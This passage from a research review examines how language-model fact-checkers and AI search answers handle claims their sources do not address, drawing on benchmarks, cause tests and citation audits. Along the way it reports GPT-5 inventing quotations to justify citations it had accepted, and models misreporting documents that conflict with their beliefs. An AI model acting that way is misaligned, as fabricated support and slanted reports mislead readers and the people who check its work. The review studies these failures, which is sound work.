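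Eight models, including the recent GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, labeled each case as one of the nine errors or as "correct". Liu and colleagues scored the models on each label with F1, which combines how many of the label's cases a model finds with how often the model is right when it uses the label. A perfect score is 1. With reasoning on, the models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on "no evidence", the easiest of the ten labels, but only between 0.19 and 0.43 on "partial evidence".

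Many of the "no evidence" cases may be off topic, so the high scores on them may not show how well models handle sources that are on topic but silent. One of the collections behind VeriCite already had a label for unrelated passages. Liu and colleagues illustrate "no evidence" with a sentence about organic materials in electronic devices that cites a paper on the mating of moths. Their "partial evidence" example is closer to the problem in PARCEL. It links a high body-mass index to heart disease, stroke, diabetes and cancer, but cites a study that does not examine cancer.

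Low scores on "partial evidence" do not show that the models accepted these citations. A model that noticed the problem but called it "over-generalization" would also lose points, and there are only 25 cases. Liu and colleagues also merge the nine errors into a single "incorrect" label, and report an average F1 of up to 0.97 for "correct" and "incorrect". But this conflicts with their other results, in which no model scored above 0.86 on "correct". Even with a perfect score on "incorrect", the average could not exceed 0.93. So VeriCite shows that models struggle to identify partial support, but it gives no reliable false support rate.

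VeriCite also includes a case that is nearly the reverse of the "leaving the scene" one. A paper describes building a training set for an "Intent Classifier", a program that works out what a user wants, and the citing sentence says that the data included user questions. The annotators accepted this as implied but flagged it as borderline. GPT-6.1 Sol rejected it because the passage does not mention user questions, and four of the other seven models also chose an error label. GPT-6.1 Sol applied the strict standard of support, while the annotators applied the liberal one. Under PARCEL's rules, GPT-6.1 Sol's answer would be correct.

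### Checkers that are too cautious

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared nine models and systems on four collections of claims and found errors in the other direction. On scientific claims and on social media posts about the climate, language models most often erred by answering "not enough information". On AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims from fact-checking websites, models answered "refuted" too often.

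These results are hard to interpret because they come mostly from systems that had to find their own evidence. One post in the climate collection says, in effect, that the ice caps are disappearing fast. The system retrieved an unrelated scientific abstract about sea-surface temperature, and the model answered "not enough information". The benchmark counts this as an error because other abstracts support the post, but the answer was correct for the abstract the model saw.

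When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retrieved evidence with passages chosen by annotators, the accuracy of two Llama models rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. In a further test on 63 AVeriTeC claims, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the expected verdict 81% of the time with no evidence, 38% with retrieved evidence and 87% with the annotators' evidence. A model can evidently score well by knowing or guessing whether a claim is true, without judging whether the evidence supports it. When a retrieved passage doesn't settle the claim, a model that says so may lose points.

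Llama 3.1 70B answered "refutes" for more than 85% of the claims in ClimateFEVER, although fewer than 20% carry that label. With those answers, it could be right at most 35% of the time. It scored 44% with retrieved evidence and 24% when given only the claim, so the 85% figure must come from the claim-only test. The figure therefore shows how the model answers when it has nothing to read, but not how it treats a passage that is silent on the claim.

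The labels are uncertain too. Two Claude models, with no human reviewers, reviewed 40 of the errors and agreed that 38% were labelling mistakes or open to debate. The instructions for ClimateFEVER also do not specify whether evidence must establish a claim to support it or need only be consistent with it. If consistency is enough, a passage that is silent on a claim could count as support.

Some systems can barely recognise insufficient evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no entry in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on the labels for insufficient and conflicting evidence. These low scores don't necessarily mean that the systems found support where there was none, because a system that answers "refuted" too often will also miss these cases.

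### A classifier that ignored its own answer

Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, compared a DeBERTa classifier with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards but much larger than DeBERTa. All four judged scientific claims from the same five sentences of the source. Of the 1,025 claims that the source did not address, the classifier marked 447 as supported and 531 as contradicted, and got only 47 right. The language models did far better:

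| Checker | False support on 1,025 unaddressed claims | Share of 858 supported claims recognised |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier | 447 (43.6%) | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 179 (17.5%) | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 (6.3%) | 74% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35 (3.4%) | 63% |

The main cause here is the rule that turned the classifier's output into a verdict, so this result does not show that small classifiers cannot recognise silence. For each sentence, DeBERTa estimated the probabilities that the sentence supported the claim, contradicted it or was neutral. The rule discarded the neutral probability and compared the other two, so that one relevant sentence could outweigh four irrelevant ones. The verdict was "not enough evidence" only when support and contradiction were almost equally likely.

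In one case, 97% of the classifier's weighted probability was neutral. Support made up 55% of the remaining 3%, above the 52% threshold, so the verdict was "supported". In 61.5% of the classifier's errors on unaddressed claims, more than 90% of the probability was neutral. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues had chosen the verdict rule using 166 claims that were all either supported or contradicted, so that set could not have exposed the problem.

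In another test, a verdict of "supported" or "contradicted" stood only when the classifier and a language model agreed, and otherwise became "not enough evidence". For Qwen3, this corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones. The result is weak evidence about combining checkers in general, because one of the two could hardly ever answer "not enough evidence" on its own.

The language models' results are more informative, but all the unaddressed claims came from one collection of clinical research and all the contradicted claims came from another. A model that did well on the first collection for any reason would therefore seem good at recognising silence.

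The models also differed in how readily they labelled claims as supported. Qwen3 had the lowest false support rate, but it answered "not enough evidence" for 33.7% of the supported claims. Mistral correctly labelled more of the supported claims, but it also labelled five times as many unaddressed claims as supported as Qwen3 did. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a similar contrast in earlier work on answering questions from retrieved text, where small models often abstained or made mistakes even when the text was sufficient, while large models answered even when it was not.

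Qwen3's false support rate of 3.4% in this test is about the same as Gemini 3 Flash's 3.7% on PARCEL. But Qwen3 missed more than a third of the supported claims, while Gemini identified nearly all of those in PARCEL.

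## Why models read support into silence: explanations and the tests of them

A false support rate measures how often a checker errs but doesn't explain why. Suppose a checker marks "No patient died during the trial" as supported by the propranolol report. It may have matched the claim to the report's topic, relied on what it learned about propranolol in training, or failed to detect that the report doesn't mention deaths. It may also have drawn the conclusion people would draw in conversation, treated the report as a complete record, or accepted very weak support. These explanations predict different conditions under which the error becomes more or less common, so experiments that change one condition at a time can test them.

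### A shared topic taken for support

A passage that supports a claim nearly always shares its subject and much of its vocabulary. A model that has learned to treat this overlap as support will be right on most examples but wrong when a passage is on topic and silent about the claim. The error should become more common as the passage gets closer to the claim's subject. Verma's legal test fits this prediction: checkers caught nearly all the citations to unrelated cases but far fewer of the citations to the wrong page of the right case.

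*Cited but Unused* (2026) looks at passages that match a claim in almost everything except the crucial detail. The experiment changed the relevant value in every passage a model received, so a model that answered from memory gave a value that none of them contained. A DeBERTa classifier then scored whether the cited passage supported each of 408 claims by Qwen2.5-7B. The 35 claims made from memory had an average support score of 0.329, compared with 0.214 for the claims based on the passages. The paper suggests that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. With only 35 such claims, the difference could be due to chance, and both averages are low, but the classifier clearly wasn't checking for the value itself.

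A shared topic can't fully explain why models accept unaddressed claims. A checker that judged only by topic would accept contradicted claims just as often. In PARCEL, where both kinds of claim keep to the ruling's topic and vocabulary, Llama 3.3 70B accepted about half of the unaddressed claims but very few of the contradicted ones. It must have compared the claims with the text closely enough to detect most conflicts. A shared topic may still make the model more likely to answer "supported" when it finds no conflict.

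### Background knowledge fills the gap

A checker may also accept a claim because its training already led it to treat the claim as true. The error should then depend on what the checker learned about the claim, regardless of what the passage contains.

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested this on LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, which are now old models. They used pairs of short sentences in which the second follows from the first, such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They then replaced the verb phrase in the first sentence with a random one, as in "George Bush resided in Texas", so that it rarely supported the second sentence. Separately, they asked each model whether the second sentence was true, false or unknown.

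LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to accept an unsupported claim if it had called the claim true, compared with 2.2 times for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 times for PaLM. A shared topic can't easily explain this, because each random sentence had the same names as its claim whether or not the model believed the claim. McKenna and colleagues inspected the altered pairs and found that 9.6% of the random sentences did support their claims. Those pairs could explain the doubling only if they were concentrated among the claims the models believed.

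In a second test, McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in both sentences with other real names, which left the correct answers unchanged. GPT-3.5 recognised 92% of the supported claims with the original names, 66% with rare names and 55% with common ones, so it had evidently relied on familiar facts for some of its correct answers. Instructions to ignore prior knowledge made little difference.

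The same models had another bias that did not depend on facts. With the names masked, they were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept an unsupported claim if the passage used rarer wording than the claim did. Although this bias is no substitute for comparing meanings, it often gives the right answer because rare words tend to be specific and common words general. For example, "she sprinted" does imply "she ran".

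Evidence from newer models is less direct. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models scored above chance on three fact-checking datasets when they saw only the claims. This shows that they often know or can guess the answer, but not that they use this knowledge when a passage is silent. The wording of a claim can also reveal its label. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes such clues, which come from how researchers built a dataset, from beliefs a model acquired in training.

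*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) compared a checker's internal state just before it answered with the state produced by an instruction to answer from general knowledge. Removing evidence moved the checker's state towards the general-knowledge state. Special training reduced this shift, although the results for the trained and untrained models overlapped on ClimateFEVER. Similar internal states suggest that the model falls back on what it knows, but they don't prove that this knowledge determined the verdict.

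The clearest recent evidence concerns the opposite error, a false alarm. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents from shared templates. One document in each pair asserts something that models believe, and the other asserts something that conflicts with that belief. In one test, 19 versions of openly available models chose among three entailment labels. Faithful labels were 13 percentage points less common when a document conflicted with the models' knowledge of facts or mathematics. The difference was 33 points for topics involving safety or social bias, and under one point for subjects where the models had no firm belief.

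The 13-point figure is the better test of background knowledge, because safety training may have increased the larger one. It is good evidence that a model's beliefs can change its judgement of what a document supports, but it doesn't show how often they lead the model to see support that isn't there. Specific knowledge can't explain why a checker accepts an invented detail, such as the length of a prison sentence in a recent court case, although a general sense of what is plausible might.

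### An absence gives the model nothing to attend to

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each step, a transformer calculates how much weight to give each piece of its input text, a process called *attention*. It can't give any weight to a missing sentence. If this explanation is right, models should find additions much more easily than omissions, and marking the gaps should help them find omissions.

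Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested both predictions in *AbsenceBench*. They gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its elements removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The 4,302 tasks used poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed code changes from GitHub. In the poetry task, the model checks a student's recitation for missing lines, which a short program could do perfectly.

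Fu and colleagues scored the answers with F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 71.2 with reasoning turned on and 63.6 without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6 with reasoning and 66.9 without, GPT-4.1 scored 49.3, and the weakest model, Mixtral 8x7B, scored 14.7. Code changes were the hardest material, with no model scoring above 40. The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* lists results for only the original 14 models, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

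Three of the models also looked for inserted lines instead of missing ones. All three scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. Fu and colleagues then put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap in the original task. The scores before and after this change were:

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 → 87.4 | 91.4 → 97.7 | 35.7 → 64.9 |
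| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2 → 50.4 | 45.0 → 59.2 | 31.3 → 46.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 → 60.7 | 58.7 → 78.9 | 29.0 → 46.8 |

The markers helped in every case, as the attention account predicts. But they also show the model where to look, which would help almost any reader, even one without a transformer's limitations. The inserted lines came from Harry Potter, so they stood out in a poem or code in a way that a missing line does not. The experiment shows that these models were bad at finding omissions, but it is weaker evidence that attention was the reason.

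*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in medicine. AI scribes draft a doctor's notes from a consultation, and developers use language models to check the notes against the transcript. The researchers made copies of accurate notes with one error in each, removing a fact from 293 copies and adding or altering one in 202. They then measured how often a checker rated the flawed copy below the accurate note, counting ties as half, so that guessing at random would score about 0.5.

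Eight versions of the checker scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Two versions showed the same difference when run again on a Gemini model. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether each was in the note worked better. On a subset of the same notes, this method scored 0.79 on omissions, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the best of the eight. The result fits the idea that a model finds an omission more easily when it has something specific to look for.

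Fox and colleagues also cite figures from their companion study as consistent with this explanation. In that study, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, collected 5,898 possible errors in notes from three commercial scribes. A panel of models then rejected every alleged error it could defensibly reject. The share that survived depended on the type of error:

| Alleged error | Number | Survived |
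|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Fabricated content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| Denial recorded as a report, or the reverse | 167 | 14.4% |
| Wrong or invented timing | 366 | 10.7% |
| Missing fact | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

These figures don't support the attention account very well. Misplaced text and overconfident plans are visible on the page, yet allegations about them survived even less often than allegations of missing facts. The census suggests that the panel upheld errors it could check and rejected those that called for judgement. Among alleged errors the panel rated highly important, 15.3% of omissions survived, about the same as the 15.7% for errors of all kinds. One of the panel's own models later reviewed 40 of the rejected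 omissions and attributed about two thirds of the rejections to a view that the fact was unimportant or did not belong in the note, but this was not an independent check.

A bigger difficulty in applying any of this to false support is that a checker judging a claim already knows what to look for, while a checker looking for omissions has to work out what might be missing. The closest match in the clinical study is a fact added to a note without support in the transcript, and the checkers did well on the group of errors that included such additions. That group also contained altered facts, which conflict with the transcript and may be easier to catch. Still, the attention account is more convincing for open questions such as "Is anything missing?" than for judging a short claim.

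### Conversational inference in a strict task

Writers leave out what they expect readers to infer, and a model trained on their text may learn to fill in what is missing. It would then treat a claim as supported when the source only hints at it, as BERT did more often than not when it inferred "not all" from "some". If this explanation is right, the errors should mostly involve claims that ordinary readers would also infer.

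The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In the study by De Santis and colleagues, people accepted most of the inferences the models had rejected. Conversational inference also can't explain why GPT-5 accepted a page about casino competition as support for a rule on reading statements in context, since no ordinary reader would infer that rule from the page. The explanation fits hints like the one about tiredness much better than cases where a passage shares only a topic with the claim.

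An argument about redundancy suggests how the habit might arise in training. Someone who writes "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I have a cat", because the reader already knows this. "One is orange" is a more natural continuation. If writers always avoided saying what already follows, a model that learned to predict their text would have to learn something about what follows from what. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested this idea with a score from earlier work by Merrill:

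E(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$).

Here p(xy) is the probability a model gives to sentence x followed by sentence y, and $ marks the end of a text. The first two terms measure how likely y is to follow x, compared with the text ending there. The last two subtract how likely y is to follow itself. A score near zero means y is as redundant after x as after itself, which in theory means x implies y. Sentences that x doesn't imply should score higher.

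The score did help to identify entailment on four standard datasets, but sentences that followed from the previous one were usually more likely, the opposite of what was expected. Merrill and colleagues attribute this to people repeating themselves. They found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences in six collections of text followed from the five sentences before them. They estimate that the rate would be at most about one in 22,000 if writers always avoided redundancy.

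This weakens the idea that models learn from text to treat whatever is unsaid as obvious, and it suggests another way they could see support where there is none. If sentences that follow logically from a passage tend to be likely continuations of it, a model could come to treat likely continuations as supported. A claim that is on topic and widely believed may also be a likely continuation, even if the passage doesn't establish it. Merrill and colleagues measured probabilities rather than checkers' verdicts, so their study doesn't show that checkers make this mistake.

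### Misjudging how complete a source is

A checker that treats a partial source as complete will judge anything the source omits to be false. If the source doesn't mention deaths, the checker will accept "No patient died" and call "A patient died" contradicted. Making clear what the source covers should correct both verdicts.

CROWN-QA gives good evidence for this for lists. A clear rule and some reasoning nearly eliminated the error when the text stated its coverage, but hardly helped when the models had to infer the coverage from the type of source. The models' written certificates also erred most often in describing the evidence. The attention account doesn't explain the improvement with stated coverage well, because a statement that a list is partial doesn't mark where the missing item would be.

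Recognising that a source is incomplete isn't always enough, because a model must also apply the right rule. Belardinelli and colleagues point out that a program could ignore what a prompt states about completeness and still score 70% on ClosureBench. Most of the benchmark's questions have the same answer whether or not the record is complete. But the program would fail every question where completeness changes the answer.

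Misjudged completeness can't explain most of the models' errors on unaddressed claims, however. Invented citations and missing details in PARCEL are affirmative claims, so a checker that mistook the ruling for a complete record would call them contradicted. But the models marked unaddressed claims as supported about three times as often as they marked them as contradicted.

### A low acceptance threshold

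Two checkers could find the same amount of support in a passage and still give different verdicts, because one requires more support before it answers "supported". If a low threshold causes false support, a stricter instruction should reduce false support but increase false alarms. The checker's ability to tell supported claims from unsupported ones should stay about the same.

Instructions can move a model's threshold a long way. In the census of clinical notes, Fox and colleagues had the same model review 1,295 alleged errors twice. It upheld 9.3% when told to reject any allegation it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% when told to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Every allegation it upheld under the strict instruction, it also upheld under the lenient one, as we would expect if the threshold had moved. The model was judging alleged errors, but the effect should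 carry over to judgements of support, since both tasks require a cut-off.

A threshold doesn't explain everything, because some checkers can't separate good cases from bad at any threshold. On the omissions in Fox and colleagues, all eight versions of the checker stayed close to chance when the threshold was moved. GPT-5.4 also caught more wrong-page citations when it reasoned at length, without raising more false alarms. A change of threshold alone would not produce that improvement.

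Training could plausibly lower the threshold. After learning to predict text, most models are trained further to give answers people prefer, and people may prefer agreement. But LLaMA and PaLM were more ready to accept claims they believed without any such training, so that error can occur without it. Zahraei and colleagues found that preference training did change how models reported sources. In one model's summaries, the gap between documents that agreed with its beliefs and documents that conflicted with them grew from 4 to 31 percentage points. This is a stronger tendency to leave out claims that conflict with the model's beliefs, which is different from a general tendency to agree. The idea that training for helpfulness makes checkers accept too many claims remains a guess.

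### What a checker's own account can show

When a checker is asked to explain an error, its answer may be misleading. GPT-5 invented quotations for wrong-page citations it had accepted, and the certificates in CROWN-QA may not have determined the verdicts that came with them.

Zahraei and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about models' rationales. When GPT-4o reasoned before summarising a document and then misreported the document's claim, its reasoning was most often about structure or style and never mentioned that the claim was changing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning more often included an open argument that the source was misinformation. A rationale may therefore show the cause of an error in one model but not in another. The study
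 covered summaries rather than verdicts on support, but nothing suggests that rationales for verdicts are more reliable. Demir and Canbaz suggest that models accept claims because the claims are legally accurate, but they also inferred this from the pattern of errors without testing the cause.

### Which explanations compete

Changing the passage, the claim or the instructions gives better evidence. For each explanation, there is a change that should make false support less common:

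| Explanation | Change that should reduce false support |
|---|---|
| Shared topic | Use an equally silent passage on a different subject |
| Background knowledge | Replace familiar names and facts with invented ones |
| Nothing to attend to | Mark the place where information is missing |
| Conversational inference | Instruct the checker that hints don't count |
| Misjudged completeness | State that the source is partial |
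| Low threshold | Require stronger support, at the cost of more false alarms |

Some of these changes test more than one explanation. Telling a model that hints don't count may also raise its threshold, so researchers need to measure false alarms as well. A sentence such as "This report does not cover deaths" both marks a gap and limits the report's coverage.

Shared topic, background knowledge, conversational inference and misjudged completeness could each explain why a particular claim looked supported. Testing opposite claims can help to separate these explanations. A checker that relies on topic should accept both "No patient died" and "A patient died", while one that relies on background knowledge or wrongly treats the report as complete should accept only the first. Researchers could distinguish the last two by testing "No patient felt dizzy". A checker that treats the report as complete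 should accept this claim too, but one that relies on background knowledge should not, because dizziness is a common side effect of propranolol.

More than one cause can still operate in the same model, or even in the same verdict. "No patient died" is on topic, probably true, and something a reader might infer from the report's silence, and all three could contribute to a verdict of "supported". A low threshold is compatible with all of these causes, because it determines how much apparent support is enough, whatever its source. The attention account is also compatible with them, since it could explain why a checker overlooks a gap but not why it then answers "supported" instead of "contradicted".

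## Audits of AI answers against their cited sources

In an audit, researchers collect answers from a working system, such as a search engine, and split each answer into claims. A judge then compares every claim with the sources the system cited. The judge is usually a language model, because there are thousands of claims to check.

An audit measures how often AI answers lack support in their cited sources, but not why. The system may have treated a page's silence as support, answered from memory, or found the right page and linked to the wrong one. The judge also marks some unsupported claims as supported, so those errors are not counted.

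### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are machine-written answers that Google places above its search results, with links to web pages. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from xAI, split the overviews into single facts and compared each fact with the text of all the pages that the overview cited. It judged 98,020 claims, using five labels:

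| Label | Share | Example claim | What the cited pages contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same statement |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. | That end time for the 2025 ceremony, and a typical running time |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | Conflicting dates, 2023 and 2024 |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon | A flight around the Moon that never enters orbit |
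| Omitted | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS |

Xu and colleagues count claims with any of the last three labels as unsupported, and these made up 11.0% of claims. Claims the pages didn't address were 2.6 times as common as claims a page contradicted.

The "vague" label is generous. In one example from Grok's instructions, the claim that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera is accepted because a page mentions "several hardware upgrades", although strictly the page doesn't address the camera. If every vague claim counted as unsupported, the rate would be 15.4%. That is probably too high, because the label also covers claims that a reader can properly infer from a page.

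The audit may also overstate the rate for other reasons. The researchers did not collect text from social media sites, which supplied 14% of the citations. Of the 9,449 claims labelled "incorrect" or "omitted", 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one such site. If those sites supported all 5,658 claims, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers' program read them, so fewer than half of the claims in the climate category passed. A claim labelled "omitted" was therefore missing from the collected text, but may have appeared on the cited page.

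The result also depends on whether one counts claims or whole overviews. Unsupported claims made up 11% of all claims, but 58.1% of the overviews contained at least one.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Let t be the true share of unsupported claims and f the share that the judge flags. The judge flags a proportion c of the unsupported claims (its catch rate, which is 100% minus its false support rate) and a proportion a of the supported ones (its false alarm rate). Then

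f = c × t + a × (1 − t), which gives t = (f − a) / (c − a).

Suppose that a judge flags 11% of claims, catches 60% of the unsupported ones and has a false alarm rate of 2%. The last two figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for Grok in this audit. The true rate would be (0.11 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or 15.5%. For 1,000 claims, this works out as follows:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
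|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 93 | 62 | 155 |
| Supported | 17 | 828 | 845 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

The lenient judge makes the system look better than it is, because 62 of the 890 claims it passed are unsupported. A catch rate of 60% is plausible, since Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly half of the unaddressed claims in PARCEL. But if the judge caught 95% of the unsupported claims, with the same false alarm rate, the true rate of unsupported claims would be 9.7%, lower than the share the judge flagged.

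To check Grok, Xu and colleagues had two people review 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label. The reviewers agreed with 98 and found that Grok had overstated the support in the other two. One of those two was among the 20 "clear" verdicts, which represent 82,933 claims. If that claim had no support and 1 in 20 "clear" verdicts were wrong in the same way, the true rate of unsupported claims would be about 15%. The rate would not change if the claim belonged under "vague". A sample of 20 is too small to determine the true rate.

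The perfect agreement on "omitted" claims is also hard to interpret. The reviewers worked from the pages that Grok had matched to each claim, but Grok was instructed to list no pages for omitted claims, so it is unclear how the reviewers would have found support that Grok had missed.

### A health audit with a stricter judge

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, also audited AI Overviews and found far less support. In September 2026 they submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. A classifier called HallOumi compared each paragraph or bullet point with its cited pages. A paragraph passed if at least half of its factual sentences had support.

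HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. In one failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview's advice was to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

This judge was too strict. Human coders reviewed 100 statements and considered 67 of them supported, but HallOumi accepted only 51 of those 67. It flagged 30 of the 33 that the coders considered unsupported. Its false alarm rate was therefore 23.9% and its catch rate 90.9%, and it had flagged 52.9% of all the statements. The formula gives

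t = (0.529 − 0.239) / (0.909 − 0.239) = 43.3%.

The corrected share of supported statements is 56.7%, almost ten points above the raw figure. Because the correction is based on only 100 statements, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%. Only one person coded each statement, so the check doesn't show how often two coders would have agreed.

Even after this correction, about 43% of the statements lacked support, compared with 11% of claims in the audit by Xu and colleagues and 5% in its small health category. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their harder questions and different judge may explain the gap. Difficulty can't explain much of it, because before correction 52.2% of statements were supported for the simplest questions, 46.3% for the most complex, and only 49.9% for short, single questions.

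A more likely reason is that the two audits used different tests. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the overview, whereas Agnoli and colleagues accepted it only from the pages attached to that statement. If the evidence is only on a page cited for another statement, the claim passes the first test but fails the second. The second test is closer to what a reader experiences when clicking the link provided. Google may also have changed the overviews between April and September, and neither audit can separate the effect of such a change from that of the different tests.

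Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, has run its own audit of AI Overviews. The Decoder reports that the linked pages did not fully support 37% of correct answers when Google used Gemini 2, and 56% when it used Gemini 3, even though Gemini 3's answers were more often correct. These figures count whole answers, so 56% doesn't necessarily conflict with an error rate of 11% per claim. According to TechSpot, Google called the test flawed and said it did not reflect real searches. TechSpot also points out that Oumi's AI tools may make mistakes.

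In the health audit, overviews with a larger share of supported statements did not give better answers. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and the correlation between these grades and the share of supported statements was 0.01. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may write largely from memory, or add links after writing the answer, but they could not test either idea.

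### How much of the source the judge reads

A judge that sees only part of a source may call a claim unsupported when the rest of the source supports it. Zhang and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They gave 14 models sections from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked them to answer 222 synthetic clinical questions, supporting each claim with a quotation. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, saw only the question, the claim and the quotation.

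The judge labelled a claim an "unsupported addition" if it included something the quotation did not mention. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting week.

Opus 5 supplied accurate quotations for 98.0% of its 658 claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Of the 401 claims with accurate quotations that fell short, 347 were unsupported additions. Zhang and colleagues then had DeepSeek search the guideline sections that each model had read for a passage supporting the whole claim. A program confirmed that the passage really appeared there. The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that had full support before and after this search:

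| Model | Supported by its quotations | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Most of what Opus 5 appeared to invent had support that it did not quote. The search covered 345 of its additions and found support for all but 29, which made up 4.4% of all its claims. Those 29 are the most likely to have come from memory or from reading too much into the text. When the researchers asked for a quotation that supported every point in the claim, instead of just a short quotation, the share of Opus 5's claims fully supported by quotations rose from 37.1% to 54.0%. Haiku gained little from the search because it often copied its quotations inaccurately.

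Two of the researchers checked the judge on 70 pairs of claims and quotations, without seeing its verdicts. Both agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" verdicts. Of the 30 claims it had called partially supported, one researcher considered four fully supported and the other considered five fully supported. In every other disagreement, the judge was also stricter than the researcher. If the judge was equally strict with Opus 5, the 37.1% should be about 45% to 47%. This check did not cover the passages the search recovered, so the 85.1% is less certain.

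The results also depended on which model judged the claims. Among Gemini 3.8 Flash's claims with accurate quotations, DeepSeek rated 73.5% as fully supported, while Grok 4.3 rated 53.6% that way.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) audited citations to scientific papers and clinical trials. Three models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek V4, searched medical databases to answer open research questions. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations pointed to a record that does not exist. GLM-5.1 judged that 15.9% of the real citations did not support the claim, while Claude Opus 4.7 put the figure at 10.6%. In one case, a model gave a roughly correct efficacy figure for a COVID-19 vaccine and named the right trial, but cited the identifier of an eye study that never mentions vaccines. An audit counts this linking mistake the same as a misreading of the right paper.

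Both judges read only the title and abstract of each source. An abstract leaves out most of a paper, so the absence of a dose or side effect from the abstract is weak evidence that the paper doesn't mention it. When Jeong repeated the check with the full text of 149 cited papers, 16.1% of the citations still lacked support. This suggests that relying on abstracts did not greatly inflate the rate, but with so few papers the true figure could be anywhere from about 11% to 23%.

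GLM-5.1 judged another 46.7% of the citations only partially supportive. Some of the missing details may well be in the papers themselves. Counting these citations as failures would raise the failure rate from 15.9% to 62.6%, so the way partial support is counted affects the rate far more than the choice between the two judges.

In an early version of the audit, a programming error reduced about 11% of the extracted claims to fragments of references, which the judge marked as unsupported because they contained no claim to assess. Jeong corrected the error before calculating the final rates.

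People without medical expertise checked a sample and flagged fewer citations than the two models acting as judges. Their agreement with the models was weak, with kappa scores of 0.29 and 0.51, compared with 0.755 between the models. The models' agreement is not good evidence that they were right, because two models that read the same abstract can both wrongly assume that the paper omits whatever the abstract omits.

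## Experiments on reducing the error

A change to a checker can lower its false support rate by helping it distinguish supported claims from unaddressed ones, or just by making it stricter. Researchers testing a remedy therefore need to report false alarms too.

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, puts a number on the difference. Suppose each claim gives the checker some impression of support, and the checker answers "supported" when the impression exceeds its acceptance threshold. In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions form one bell curve for supported claims and a lower one for unaddressed claims, and the two curves are equally wide. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

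d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, F is its false support rate, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Moving the threshold changes H and F but leaves d′ the same.

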